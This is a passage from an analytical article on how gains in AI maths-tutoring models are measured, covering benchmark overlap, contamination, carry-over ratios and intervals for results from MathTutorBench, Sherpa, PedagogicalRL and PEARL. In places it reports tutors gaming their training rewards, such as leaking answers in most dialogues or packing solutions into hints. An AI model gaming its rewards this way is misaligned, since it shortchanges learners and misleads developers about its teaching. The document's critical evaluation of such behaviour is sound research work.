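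MathTutorBench draws on MathDial and its sources, so it may overlap with the training data of a tutor fine-tuned on MathDial. Its problem-solving task uses the collection that MathDial's problems came from, and its diagnosis tasks use the wrong solutions that MathDial's conversations are based on. The models in the original MathDial experiments received the problem, the correct solution and the student's wrong solution as input, so a tutor trained the same way may already have seen the answers to some diagnosis items. In many scaffolding items, the tutor continues a MathDial conversation and its reply is compared with the MathDial teacher's.

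The scorer's training data includes MathDial teachers' questions, used directly as preferred replies. It also includes data from MRBench, where Maurya and colleagues used the MathDial teacher's next turn as the expert reply. A tutor that imitates these teachers is therefore imitating a style the scorer was trained to prefer.

The croissant problem shows how complete the overlap could be. If its conversation comes from MathDial, as the student's long, tidy explanation suggests, the tutor may have trained on the problem, the correct answer of $32, the mistaken answer of $64 and the teacher's reply. Knowing the problem and the mistake would make it easier to write a better reply than the teacher's, though merely copying the teacher's reply wouldn't win the scaffolding comparison, because both would get the same score.

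Training the tutor only on MathDial's training split would not prevent this overlap, because the training and test splits share problems. Some benchmark items may also come from the training split. The main and hard scaffolding sets have 1,477 items in total, and Bridge has only 700 snippets, so at least 777 items should come from MathDial. MathDial's test split has only about 570 conversations, so either some conversations supply more than one item or some items come from the training split. Macina and colleagues do not specify which. The safest approach is to compare the tutor's training problems with the published benchmark items and remove every match.

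Macina and colleagues kept the scorer's training problems out of its validation test, but that doesn't protect the scores of tutors trained on MathDial from overlap. They also note that a model could exploit an unknown pattern in the data, and say they reduced this risk by using several data sources. Of these sources, however, only Bridge is outside the lineage of datasets that runs from GSM8K to StepVerify. The developer of a tutor trained on MathDial can therefore report its win rate on Bridge items separately. Those problems and pupils would be new to the tutor, although the scorer has trained on some Bridge dialogues.

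A cleaner test requires material from outside the family. Ai2 built *TutorMoments-Preview* from 462 transcripts of sessions at a tutoring organisation, so the pupils and their mistakes are real, though the subject is still maths. TutorBench also uses a different scorer and, for most items, a different subject. A new scorer has to be reliable, and Scale Labs reports that the TutorBench judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.78 and 0.75, on 250 examples).

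### Contamination

Contamination means that test material was in the data used to pretrain a model, before anyone trained it to tutor. It is harder to detect than overlap with the tutoring data because most companies don't publish their pretraining data. GSM8K has been public since 2021 and MathDial since 2023, so any recent model may have trained on both.

Macina and colleagues call evaluation like their own problem-solving task "popular, saturated, and contaminated". They keep the task to show how a model balances subject expertise with teaching, and it is still useful for that. SocraticLM solved 73% of the problems, compared with 88% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it was trained from. Even if some of that 88% came from memorized problems, a 15-point fall after tutoring training is a warning sign. A high score alone would be weak evidence of how well either model handles unfamiliar problems.

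Contamination distorts the gain from tutoring training less than it distorts the scores themselves, because the tutor and its base model share the same pretraining and so start with the same memory of the test. Some distortion remains, however. If the base model already solves nearly everything, there's little room to measure an improvement. Tutoring training could also make a model better at using what it has memorized. A tutor that has memorized the answer to a problem can write a good hint without solving the problem first, but it might not manage this with an unfamiliar problem.

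One check is to change the numbers in a problem but keep the student's mistake. Suppose the committee has 30 people and croissants cost $9 a dozen. Margaret needs 60 croissants, or five dozen, for $45. A student who again allows two croissants per sandwich counts 120, or ten dozen, and answers $90. A tutor that still steers the student towards the original answer of $32 is relying on memory. The developer should run the tutor and the base model on both versions. If the gain is much smaller on the altered versions, some of it probably depended on familiar problems.

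Test items built from new conversations also protect against overlap, because a model can't have been pretrained on conversations recorded after its training ended. This protection lasts only until later models train on the published items, so a benchmark needs new or private items from time to time.

### KMP-Bench and its training data

Shi and colleagues used the same pipeline to make their benchmark and their training data. It starts with a school maths problem. A language model, mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash, writes follow-up questions, practice problems, explanations of common confusions and corrections of wrong solutions. A model then plans a lesson around this material and assigns one or two of six teaching principles to each tutor turn. Finally, a model turns the plan into a full dialogue.

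For the benchmark, the researchers applied the pipeline to problems from nine datasets and had people review the lesson plans. The reviewers removed 451 of the 5,910 plans, and the final set has about 4,600 dialogues. For the training data, KMP-Pile, the researchers started from another collection, Orca-Math, and replaced the human reviewers with a language model. This produced 150,000 dialogues.

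The seed problems therefore come from different collections, but the lesson types, invented pupils and teaching principles are the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores a tutor's reply by comparing it with the original tutor turn, which came from the pipeline. A tutor trained on KMP-Pile has already learned from 150,000 dialogues like the reference.

The researchers trained a model, KMP-LM-7B, on this data. The table gives its overall score on the benchmark's dialogues, which is how often its replies beat the reference, averaged across the criteria.

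| Model | Tutoring data | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | None | 23.6 |
| MathChat-sync-LLM | Maths dialogues from another project | 15.3 |
| TutorChat-LLM | Dialogues based on textbooks | 31.9 |
| KMP-LM-7B | KMP-Pile | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 54.7 |

The reported gain is 13.4 points over Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. But the researchers started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version without instruction training, and included 208,000 general conversations in KMP-LM's training data. Some of the gain could come from those conversations, since general chat models do well on this benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size with no special tutoring training, scored 17.7 points higher than KMP-LM.

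TutorChat-LLM is a better comparison because the researchers trained it from the same starting model as KMP-LM and for the same number of steps. KMP-LM scores 5.1 points higher. This comparison may still favour KMP-LM, because its training dialogues came from the same pipeline as the test. The paper does not report whether TutorChat-LLM was also trained on the general conversations.

Gains varied widely on the separate tests of tutoring skills. The share of follow-up problems solved rose by only 1.4 points, from 76.1% to 77.5%. Scores rose by 32.5 points for writing follow-up problems, to 81.1, and by 30.4 points for writing similar practice problems, to 83.2. On both writing tasks, KMP-LM scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash (75.0 and 73.2), which had written most of the pipeline's material and was also the judge. Because KMP-LM has only 7 billion parameters, it more likely learned to write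 the kind of problem that this pipeline produces and this judge accepts, rather than becoming better than Gemini at writing problems in general.

The improvement in correcting students' wrong solutions, from 52.3% to 63.4%, is more convincing because a corrected solution has an answer that can be checked. However, it was measured on wrong solutions generated in the same way as those in the training data.

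The researchers also checked the judge against human graders, who agreed with it on about 90% of decisions. But the check covered replies from three leading models and none from KMP-LM, so it can't show whether the judge overrates replies written in the pipeline's style. The paper reports no test of KMP-LM on an outside benchmark. Its results show that the training works for new problems within the same kind of lesson, but not whether KMP-LM would keep any advantage on MathTutorBench or with a teacher as the judge.

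### TeachLM's tutor and student

*TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) is an example from outside mathematics. Perczel and Chow run Polygence, a company that pairs students with expert tutors for research projects, which typically last four to six months. Its records contain more than 100,000 hours of tutoring in over 150 subjects. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on these records to act as tutors, and Gemini 2.0 Flash to act as students.

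During training, the student model's prompt included an ID for each project. To test a tutor, the researchers reused the prompts of ten students from training, so that the model would reproduce each one's manner, and added facts the student had mentioned in the original conversation. Each tutor had ten conversations with each simulated student, and the researchers scored the conversations on six measures.

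| Measure | Human tutors | Most untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words spoken by the student | About 30% | 5–15% |
| Words per tutor turn | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions per turn that contains any | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before the tutor ends the session | 150–160 | 30–80 |
| Share of known facts about the student that come up | 100% by definition | 40–45% |
| Checks coding skills before a coding project | Nearly always | 50–80% of the time |

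Training moved the tutors closer to the human figures on all six measures. The student's share of the talking doubled, and conversations had 50% more turns. However, Perczel and colleagues point out that a tutor could satisfy all six measures by following simple instructions in a prompt, without teaching well.

The tutor, the student and the human target figures all come from the records of one company, Polygence. This matters especially for the student's share of the talking, which depends on both the tutor and the student. A student model trained on replies to Polygence tutors may talk more when a tutor sounds like one of them. The same tutor might still get one-word replies from a pupil who came for homework help.

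The paper also doesn't say whether the researchers excluded the ten students' projects from the tutor's training. If they didn't, the tutor may have trained on the human tutors' half of the same conversations. The researchers also used the six measures to choose which saved version of the tutor to highlight, so those measures weren't a fully independent test of that version.

Some evidence suggests that the student model is realistic. In an earlier trial, 71 people used a Polygence tutor based on GPT-4 and contributed 10.5% of the words. An untrained simulated student talking to GPT-4 contributed 22.2%, and training on Polygence's records brought the student model closer to the real users. This check is useful because the tutor was not trained on Polygence data, but it covers only how much the student says and asks, and the users came from the same company as the training records.

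In the only other test of the trained tutors, staff played students and reported shorter replies and more natural conversations. The researchers say elsewhere in the paper that even people with relevant expertise, including themselves, are poor at imitating students. They report no results from outside benchmarks and plan a larger human evaluation. The results are good evidence that training on these records makes a model's conversations look more like the company's own tutoring, but weak evidence about other learners.

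Two easy changes would have made the test more informative. The researchers could have excluded ten students from the training of both models, and they could have repeated the test with a simulated student built from someone else's data. Leaving out a whole field, such as biology, would also have tested whether the tutor's new manner carries over to projects in a field it had not trained on.

### A form for any paper

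Readers can make the same comparison for any published gain. "Same" means the training and test material come from one source, even if the individual items differ. "Related" means the sources differ but share an ancestor, a builder or a language model. "New" means there is no known link. The columns below show the comparison for five tests.

| Respect | MathDial-trained tutor on MathTutorBench | KMP-LM on KMP-Bench | TeachLM with its simulated students | Sherpa with unseen student types | Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor on MathTutorBench |
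|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Same, except Bridge items | Related | Same | Same | Related |
| Subject | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Language | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Learner | Same, except Bridge items | Same | Related | Related | New |
| Dialogue length | Same | Same | Same | Same | New |
| Reply format | Same | Same | Same | Same | New |
| Scorer | Related | Related | Related | Same | Related |
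| Teaching principles | Same | Same | Same | Same | Related |

A tutor trained purely by imitation has no scorer in training, so the reader should compare the test's scorer and reference replies with the source of the training dialogues. That is why KMP-LM and TeachLM get "related" for the scorer.

Some tests are less independent of the training than they appear. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their tutor on problems from Big-Math, a collection that includes GSM8K, and several of the researchers had also built MathTutorBench and its scorer. The test problems and the scorer therefore count as related to the training. The other simulated students and the outside judge in the PEARL tests count as related too, because language models played every student and Gemini models had also labelled the training data.

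If a paper doesn't give the information for a row, the reader should write "not stated" and assume that training and evaluation are the same in that respect until the researchers say otherwise.

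## Measuring how much of a gain carries over

After identifying what is new in a test, a developer can measure how much of the tutor's improvement carries over to it. This takes four scores, which come from running both the base model and the tutor model on a test that matches the training and on one that does not.

### Two gains and a ratio

1. Give both models the same items, prompt and decoding settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words and how long its reply can be.
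2. Score both in distribution. The tutor's score minus the base model's is the in-distribution gain.
3. Score both out of distribution on the same measure, and subtract again.
4. Divide the out-of-distribution gain by the in-distribution gain.
5. Report the four scores, both gains and the ratio, with intervals.

So

carry-over ratio = out-of-distribution gain ÷ in-distribution gain.

The share of a gain that carries over is the gain on the new test divided by the in-distribution gain. A ratio of 1 means the whole gain carries over, and 0 means none does. A negative ratio means a tutor that improved in distribution does worse than its base model on the new test. Both gains must be on the same scale, since dividing a rise in win rate by a rise in student success gives a meaningless number. The ratio also doesn't show how large the gains are. A tutor that gains 2 points on both tests has a ratio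 of 1, while one that gains 20 points in distribution and 15 on the new test has a ratio of 0.75 but is more useful. If the interval for the in-distribution gain includes zero, the developer should report the gains and leave out the ratio.

Comparing a trained tutor with its base model under the same prompt can still be misleading. The trained tutor may ask guiding questions whatever the prompt says, while the base model does so only when told to. Under a plain prompt, the comparison then attributes to training a gain that a sentence of instructions could have achieved. *The Assistance Dilemma* addresses this by testing under a plain prompt and again under one that states the benchmark's rubric. The gain under the plain prompt shows how training changed the tutor's default behaviour, and the gain under the rubric prompt shows what training adds to good instructions.

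### PedagogicalRL

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PedagogicalRL, which rewards student success and subtracts a penalty λ for rejected tutoring. From the Big-Math problems with a single numerical answer, they kept those that Llama 3.1 8B solved in 1% to 60% of 64 attempts, and used 10,000 for training and 500 for testing. Llama 3.1 8B also played the student. About half of the dialogues opened with the student's attempt at a solution, and the other half opened with the tutor.

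The training judge, Qwen2.5-14B, assessed each finished dialogue using one prompt about answer leakage and another about helpfulness, which covered tone and whether the tutor dominated the conversation. It gave two verdicts per prompt, and the tutor was penalized unless all four were positive. Gemma 3 27B, a model from another family, judged leakage on the held-out problems, so the tutor could not benefit from quirks of the training judge.

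The last column of the table averages the four teaching scores on MathTutorBench, two with the simple prompt and two with the detailed one.

| Tutor | Rise in student success | Dialogues with a leaked answer | MathTutorBench teaching average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.3 points | 29.3% | 49.5% |
| Trained by imitation | 8.9 points | 36.0% | 59.5% |
| PedagogicalRL, λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% | 52.3% |
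| PedagogicalRL, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% | 59.3% |
| PedagogicalRL, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% | 64.8% |

With λ at 1.25, student success rose by 17.8 points more than with the base model, leakage roughly halved, and the tutor's teaching average on the outside benchmark was 15.3 points higher. Accuracy on that benchmark's maths problems fell slightly, from 87% to 83%, as did mistake location, from 39% to 35%. We can't calculate a carry-over ratio because the tests inside and outside the training distribution used different measures.

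Results from the two kinds of test can also conflict. The tutor trained by imitation helped its students less than the base model did and leaked more answers, yet it gained 10 points on MathTutorBench. The tutor with no penalty gave away the answer in nine out of ten dialogues but scored slightly above the base model on the benchmark. MathTutorBench collects only one reply per conversation, so a tutor loses no points if it starts with a reasonable question and gives the answer two turns later. A developer who ran only this outside benchmark would have missed each tutor's worst fault.

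Leakage rose from 10.6% at λ = 0.75 to 18.4% at 1.0, then fell to 5.4% at 1.5. A heavier penalty should not cause more leakage, so some of these differences probably come from chance in training. Comparing two neighbouring values of λ therefore gives weak evidence about which is better.

### How Sherpa trains a tutor

Xu and colleagues used the same measure for all their simulated students, including the held-out types, so a ratio can be calculated from their results. They trained their tutor from Qwen3-8B and used Qwen3-1.7B, a much weaker model, as the student. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The researchers removed those that were too hard for the tutor or already easy for the student, leaving 759 for training and 528 for testing.

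Each lesson has three stages. The tutor solves the problem privately, then teaches the student for up to ten turns. Finally, the student attempts the same problem eight times with the lesson in its context and eight times without it. The reward is

reward = share correct with the lesson − share correct without it.

During the lesson, every tutor message must pass two checks, called gates, before it reaches the student. A language model runs both. The guidance gate blocks a message that contains the final answer or a calculation that produces it. In the croissant problem, it would block "$32" and "4 × 8" but allow "she needs four dozen". The check is mechanical, so if the answer to a problem were 2, it might also block a harmless mention of step 2.

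The adaptive gate blocks messages that do not offer the kind of help the student prefers. For example, one type of student prefers feedback on its latest attempt, and another prefers a comparison of two alternatives. When a message is blocked, the student model never receives it, and the tutor gets a scripted complaint, such as a request for the step-by-step plan. Blocked messages earn no reward. The tutor is not told the student's type and has to infer it from the replies.

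Xu and colleagues added the adaptive gate because prompting alone did not create distinct students. When they only described a preference in the student's prompt, the student usually kept solving the problem even when the teaching did not suit it.

### Sherpa's carry-over ratio

The researchers trained the tutor with four student types and held out three others. The table shows how often each type answered correctly after a lesson and what share of the tutor's messages passed both gates.

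| Student's preference | In training? | Correct, base model | Correct, tutor model | Gain | Messages accepted, base → tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 53.2% | 76.2% | +23.0 | 83.0% → 82.5% |
| Feedback on its attempt | Yes | 50.7% | 78.2% | +27.5 | 53.3% → 81.4% |
| The current subgoal | Yes | 48.4% | 72.7% | +24.3 | 44.4% → 57.3% |
| Two alternatives compared | Yes | 44.1% | 60.7% | +16.6 | 24.5% → 36.1% |
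| The reason for a step | No | 54.4% | 77.1% | +22.7 | 38.5% → 60.9% |
| One step demonstrated | No | 47.8% | 51.8% | +4.0 | 25.7% → 21.3% |
| An independent check | No | 41.5% | 66.4% | +24.9 | 43.0% → 62.6% |

Average accuracy rose from 47.9% to 65.1% on the held-out types, a gain of 17.2 points, and from 49.1% to 72.0% on the trained types, a gain of 22.9 points. The carry-over ratio is 17.2 ÷ 22.9 = 0.75.

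Some papers report only the overall and out-of-distribution averages, but a reader can use these to calculate the in-distribution average. With four trained types and three held-out ones, it is (7 × overall − 3 × out-of-distribution) ÷ 4. For Sherpa, whose overall scores are 48.6% and 69.0%, this formula gives in-distribution averages of 49.1% and 71.9%, which match the published figures apart from rounding.

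The ratio of 0.75 is an average that does not describe any of the held-out student types well. Two of them gained about as much as the trained types, while the student who wants one step demonstrated gained only 4 points. This student accepts a message only if the tutor carries out exactly one step, explains it briefly and stops. The tutor did this less often after training.

The ratio also varies between training runs. Xu and colleagues trained the tutor three times with different random seeds and got ratios of 0.75, 0.63 and 0.76. A tutor built on another base model, Ministral 3 8B, gained 19.9 points on trained types and 9.4 on held-out types, a ratio of 0.47. It was trained for 300 updates, compared with 1,500 for the main tutor. A variant of the Qwen tutor trained for 500 updates had a similar ratio, 0.48, so carry-over may improve with longer training.

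The comparison breaks the rule about using the same prompt in one respect. The trained tutors wrote private reasoning before each message, but the base model replied directly because it struggled with the required format. This difference probably explains little of the gain, because a tutor trained only with the student with no preference used the same private reasoning and reached only 52.0% overall, compared with 48.6% for the base model.

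### What the Sherpa tutor learned

The tutor seems to have learned mainly to write more useful messages, although Xu and colleagues present the result as the tutor learning to adapt to its students. The student with no preference gained 23 points even though the share of accepted messages did not change. In a separate test, the researchers stopped each lesson after the first accepted message. The student's accuracy had risen by 4.1 points with the base model and 24.7 points with the trained tutor. The trained tutor also needed fewer accepted messages per lesson, 1.4 compared with 2.6.

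The tutor can increase this reward by putting more of the solution in its messages. A message that leaves the student only one calculation could earn nearly the full reward but teach little that helps with another problem. The published results don't show how often the tutor sent such messages.

Training with demanding students seems to matter. The tutor trained only with the no-preference student gained 9.9 points with that student and an average of just over 2 points with the other six. A tutor trained only with the subgoal student did far better. It scored 68.2% overall, almost as high as the 69.0% from training with all four types, but it averaged 59.9% with the three held-out types, compared with 65.1% for the tutor trained with all four.

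The researchers also replaced the student model to test whether the tutor's gains were specific to Qwen3-1.7B, the original student. Scores on held-out preference types rose 13.0 points with Llama 3.1 8B as the student and 6.5 with Gemma 3 1B, so the tutor improved results even when both the student and the preference were new to it. These gains are 0.57 and 0.28 times the original in-distribution gain of 22.9 points. Gemma's figure is low partly because that student improved less than the others under every teaching strategy. PedagogicalRL, which Xu and colleagues retrained on Qwen3-8B for comparison, gained 4.1 points overall with the original student but only 1.0 with Llama, and it lost 0.3 with Gemma.

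### Sherpa on MathTutorBench

MathTutorBench changes the problems, the reply format and the scorer. The results cover the base model, the retrained PedagogicalRL tutor, Sherpa and a large general-purpose model.

| MathTutorBench task | Qwen3-8B | PedagogicalRL | Sherpa | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 92.1% | 93.0% | 93.2% | 97.6% |
| Mistake location | 37.1% | 18.7% | 30.3% | 80.3% |
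| Scaffolding, simple prompt | 33.1% | 52.8% | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| Instruction following, detailed prompt | 74.0% | 76.6% | 90.3% | 69.9% |
| Teaching average, including hard items | 52.5% | 63.2% | 79.2% | 72.4% |

The teaching average rose by 26.7 points, so the training clearly changed how the tutor replies to problems and students that were not in its training data. But the base model with the detailed prompt scored 74.0%, slightly more than the trained tutor with the simple prompt. Much of the 39-point gain under the simple prompt is therefore behaviour the base model already shows when prompted in detail. The 16-point gain under the detailed prompt is a better measure of what the training added.

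The tutor became worse at locating mistakes. Its score fell from 37.1% to 30.3%, a drop too large to be explained by the choice of 2,004 items, and PedagogicalRL's score fell further. All three scores are below what always answering "no mistake" might score. Still, the tutor's replies won more comparisons than Gemini's, even though the tutor found the first wrong step far less often than Gemini did. A reply can apparently score well on this benchmark even when the tutor can't locate the student's mistake. Training can also eliminate a useful behavior. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, the share of the trained tutor's moves that asked the student to work independently fell to zero.

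### Penalties for blocked messages

In the standard version of Sherpa, a blocked message earns nothing. Xu and colleagues also trained two versions that lost points for each one.

| Penalty | MathTutorBench teaching average | Gain, trained types | Gain, held-out types | Carry-over ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 22.9 | 17.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 70.6% | 23.6 | 16.3 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 66.0% | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.31 |

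The small penalty made almost no difference with the simulated students but lowered the MathTutorBench score by 8.6 points. A developer who tested only with those students would not have noticed the drop. The larger penalty lowered scores everywhere and removed most of the gain on the held-out types.

Xu and colleagues conclude that penalties based on fixed criteria harm generalisation, while rewarding student improvement lets broader teaching ability develop. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that deducting points for blocked messages harms generalisation. All three versions used gates, which are themselves fixed criteria, and differed only in whether a blocked message lost points or earned none. A tutor that loses points may settle on messages that are sure to pass and stop trying others.

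In PedagogicalRL, by contrast, the teaching average rose from 52.3% without a penalty to 64.8% with λ at 1.25. This difference makes sense because PedagogicalRL has no gate, so without a penalty nothing stops the tutor from giving away the answer. Sherpa's gate already keeps the answer from the student. A penalty may therefore be necessary in PedagogicalRL but harmful in Sherpa.

### What teachers thought of Sherpa's replies

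The researchers also asked 96 high school teachers to compare replies by the trained tutor and the base model. They took 80 maths conversations and had Gemini add to the student's last message a sentence asking for one of four kinds of help. Two of these matched preferences from training, but requests for the reasoning behind a step and for warnings about easy mistakes did not. Both models received the same prompt, and the teachers did not know which model had written each reply.

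Excluding ties, the teachers preferred the trained tutor in 79.6% of judgments. They preferred it in 80.7% of judgments for the requests it was trained on and 78.4% for the new ones, so nearly all of the advantage carried over. This was an easier test of adaptation than the simulated lessons because the student stated what it wanted, so the tutor did not have to infer it. Some teachers preferred the base model because they found the trained tutor's explanations potentially overwhelming, which fits the idea that training made each message fuller.

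The 960 judgments are not independent, because three teachers judged each pair of replies and each conversation supplied four pairs. Treating all the untied judgments as independent gives a margin of error of 2.6 points, while counting each conversation only once gives 8.8. The true margin is somewhere between the two, and the preference for the trained tutor is clear even with the wider one.

### PEARL under different judges

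Chang and colleagues tested whether their gain depended on the scorer. PEARL's reward comes from eight scores that their own reward model, PEARL-RM, gives to a whole dialogue. They scored the finished tutor with PEARL-RM and then with an outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Cognitive load" means keeping explanations short and clear, and "metacognition" means getting students to check and explain their own thinking. A higher leakage score means the tutor gave less away.

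| Dimension | PEARL-RM, base → tutor | Gain | Outside judge, base → tutor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.9 → 94.0 | +6.1 | 85.7 → 88.6 | +2.9 |
| Leakage control | 63.8 → 89.3 | +25.5 | 41.1 → 76.5 | +35.4 |
| Completeness | 93.1 → 96.1 | +3.0 | 92.2 → 94.7 | +2.5 |
| Cognitive load | 89.3 → 94.4 | +5.1 | 72.3 → 86.9 | +14.6 |
| Guidance | 79.1 → 88.6 | +9.5 | 73.1 → 77.3 | +4.2 |
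| Metacognition | 50.0 → 95.0 | +45.0 | 37.0 → 82.6 | +45.6 |
| Adaptivity | 81.2 → 90.7 | +9.5 | 60.9 → 73.5 | +12.6 |
| Emotional support | 92.6 → 95.1 | +2.5 | 90.7 → 93.3 | +2.6 |
| Average | 79.6 → 92.9 | +13.3 | 69.1 → 84.2 | +15.1 |

The gains in accuracy and in guidance, the dimension closest to scaffolding, were each less than half as large under the outside judge. The average doesn't show this because metacognition and leakage control account for two thirds of the total gain under either scorer. A developer who mainly wants good guiding questions should expect an improvement of about 4 points rather than 15.

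The tutor's average score rose 15.1 points under the outside judge and 13.3 under PEARL-RM, a ratio of 1.14. But the outside judge gave the base model a lower score, which left more room to improve. The tutor gained 49% of the points the base model had been missing under the outside judge, compared with 65% under PEARL-RM. The ratio alone therefore doesn't mean that the tutor improved more in the outside judge's view. When two scorers use the scale differently, it helps to report both calculations.

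The choice of scorer also changed how the tutor compared with other models. PEARL-RM scored it slightly above GPT-5.1 (92.9 to 91.8), but the outside judge scored it lower (84.2 to 85.7). Teachers who compared whole dialogues blind also favored GPT-5.1, preferring it in 52% of cases and the PEARL tutor in 38%, with the rest tied. Against its own base model, the tutor won 64% of comparisons and lost 31%. The improvement over the base model is therefore well supported, but PEARL-RM overrates the tutor relative to a model that was not trained on its scores.

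The gain was 11.0 points with the simulated students from MathDial and 14.9 points with those from SocraticLM, which gives ratios of 0.83 and 1.12. These scores appear to come from PEARL-RM, since its figures for the original student are the same in both sets of results. If so, these tests changed the student but not the scorer.

Chang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. This could have shown which part produces a gain that carries over, but PEARL-RM scored every version, so it is unclear which improvements an outside judge would have confirmed. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6 but lengthened dialogues from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. In the final version, a penalty for long dialogues brought them back to 6.9 rounds. The penalty also raised the average score, though the guidance score fell from 93.3 to 88.6.

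### Putting an interval on a gain

The hard scaffolding set in MathTutorBench has 327 items. The Sherpa tutor won 220 of them (67.3%), and its base model won 106 (32.4%). The usual formula gives the tutor's win rate a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.673 × 0.327 ÷ 327), or 5.1 percentage points, so the interval is 62% to 72%.

The gain of 34.9 points needs its own interval. Treating the two win rates as independent gives a margin of 7.2 points. But both models replied to the same 327 conversations, and a paired calculation uses that. Let b be the number of items that only the tutor won, and c the number that only the base model won. For n items,

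margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n.

The difference b − c is 220 − 106 = 114. If the base model alone won 20 items (c = 20), b would be 134 and the margin of error would be 6.4 points, compared with 5.2 points if c were 0. The published win rates don't determine b and c individually, so researchers should publish the result for every item.

The choice of items is only one source of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "data noise" from prediction noise, which arises when a model gives different replies to the same item. Averaging the scores of several replies per item reduces prediction noise. The interval above also treats the items as unrelated, which makes it too narrow when some come from the same conversation, because those items provide less information than items from different conversations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against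 using the usual formula when a test has fewer than a few hundred items and proposes Bayesian intervals, including a version for related questions.

The simplest way to find a confidence interval for a carry-over ratio is the bootstrap. The developer draws problems at random from the test, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. They calculate both gains and the ratio, then repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the ratios gives the 95% confidence interval. If the two tests use different problems, the developer resamples each separately. Xu and colleagues used the bootstrap for student accuracy, drawing 10,000 sets of problems and keeping all seven student types together for each problem.

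None of these intervals accounts for how much scores would vary if the tutor were trained again. For Sherpa's overall accuracy of 69.0%, the choice of problems gives a margin of about 2.2 points. The scores of the three training runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Combining the two sources of variation gives a margin of about 4.5 points for a single run, roughly twice the published margin, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) handles this well by stating that its intervals reflect only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test problems, and by reporting the results of each training run separately.

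The formulas also assume that the scorer is right. If it favours the tutor's style, adding items narrows the interval but does not remove the bias.

### Other subjects

Very few tests show whether a tutoring gain carries over to a new subject. PedagogicalRL, Sherpa and PEARL were tested as tutors only in maths. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also ran one version of their tutor on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, where its accuracy barely changed, from 77.9% to 77.3%. This shows that the model kept its knowledge of other subjects, but not that it can teach them.

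OmniEdu comes closest to measuring how much of a gain carries over. Liang and colleagues trained three models on about 70,000 examples, including school subjects, curriculum tasks and tutoring, and tested them on MathTutorBench and on TutorBench, which covers mostly science. The table gives the change in points after training. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for text-only items and the second is for items with images.

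| Model | MathTutorBench scaffolding | TutorBench overall | TutorBench explanations | TutorBench feedback | TutorBench hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniEdu-4B | +55.4 | +1.2 | −5.6, +0.9 | −1.4, −1.4 | +5.7, +9.5 |
| OmniEdu-9B | +61.3 | +2.8 | −1.8, −2.0 | +0.7, +3.0 | +16.2, +5.2 |
| OmniEdu-27B | +21.6 | +0.8 | −4.0, −4.5 | +3.6, +0.7 | +6.7, +4.7 |

The models gained a lot on MathTutorBench and very little on TutorBench. But the overall TutorBench scores combine larger changes in opposite directions. All three models got better at giving hints, and they mostly got worse at explaining things to a student who had asked a follow-up question. Training seems to have shifted the models towards hinting, which helps on the first kind of item and hurts on the second.

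The fall in explanation scores is not evidence that teaching skills fail to carry over to science, because the two suites differ in scoring and format as well as subject, and OmniEdu's training was not limited to maths. The training included about 3,500 examples from a source named TutorBench-v6, none of which overlapped with the final tests. The 27B model gives the fairest comparison because the two smaller models started from versions without instruction training, so part of their gain on MathTutorBench may come from learning to follow prompts.

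Other work outside maths addresses different questions. TeachLM was tested only within one company, and *StudentSim* only within chess. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) varies the topics and simulated students during training so that the trained planner will work with new ones. However, the planner only chooses what to teach next, while a separate language model holds the conversation. Success would show that the planning carries over, not that a tutor model's own replies do.

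A developer could test directly whether gains carry over to other subjects by running a tutor trained only in maths, along with its base model, on TutorBench's physics, chemistry and biology items and reporting each subject separately. This would be simple to set up, and the main difficulty is that each subject has few items. The margin of error is about one point for a score on the whole benchmark, but it would be about two and a half for a subject with a sixth of the items. That is precise enough to detect a gain of 10 points, but not one as small as OmniEdu's.

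## Finding out whether a tutor has learned the benchmark's conventions

A high carry-over ratio shows that something the tutor learned still earns points under new conditions. That could be better teaching, or a habit that the scorer rewards wherever it appears. Testing on more held-out problems won't show which it is if the scorer stays the same. In the lesson-planning study by Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, a metric rose while educators' ratings fell, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better teaching.

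### The adaptivity index

To measure whether a tutor fits its teaching to the learner, the researchers had a language model write 2,000 short descriptions of learners. Each description implies five facts: what the learner already knows, how far along they are, whether they work with guidance, in a group or alone, how demanding the goal is, and what kind of subject it is. The tutor designs five activities for the learner. For each activity, it makes five choices with four options each, such as how difficult the content is and how much support to give.

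A plan therefore contains 25 choices. The researchers used theories of learning to draw up tables in advance that give each option a score from −1 to +1 for each relevant fact about the learner. A choice's score is the average from the two or three tables that apply to it, and the adaptivity index is the average of all 25 scores.

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged +0.29 across the 2,000 cases. To try to improve on this, the researchers used Qwen3-32B, an open model they could train. They took 589 cases of the kinds where Gemini was weakest, worked out the highest-scoring plan for each, and trained Qwen to reproduce it.

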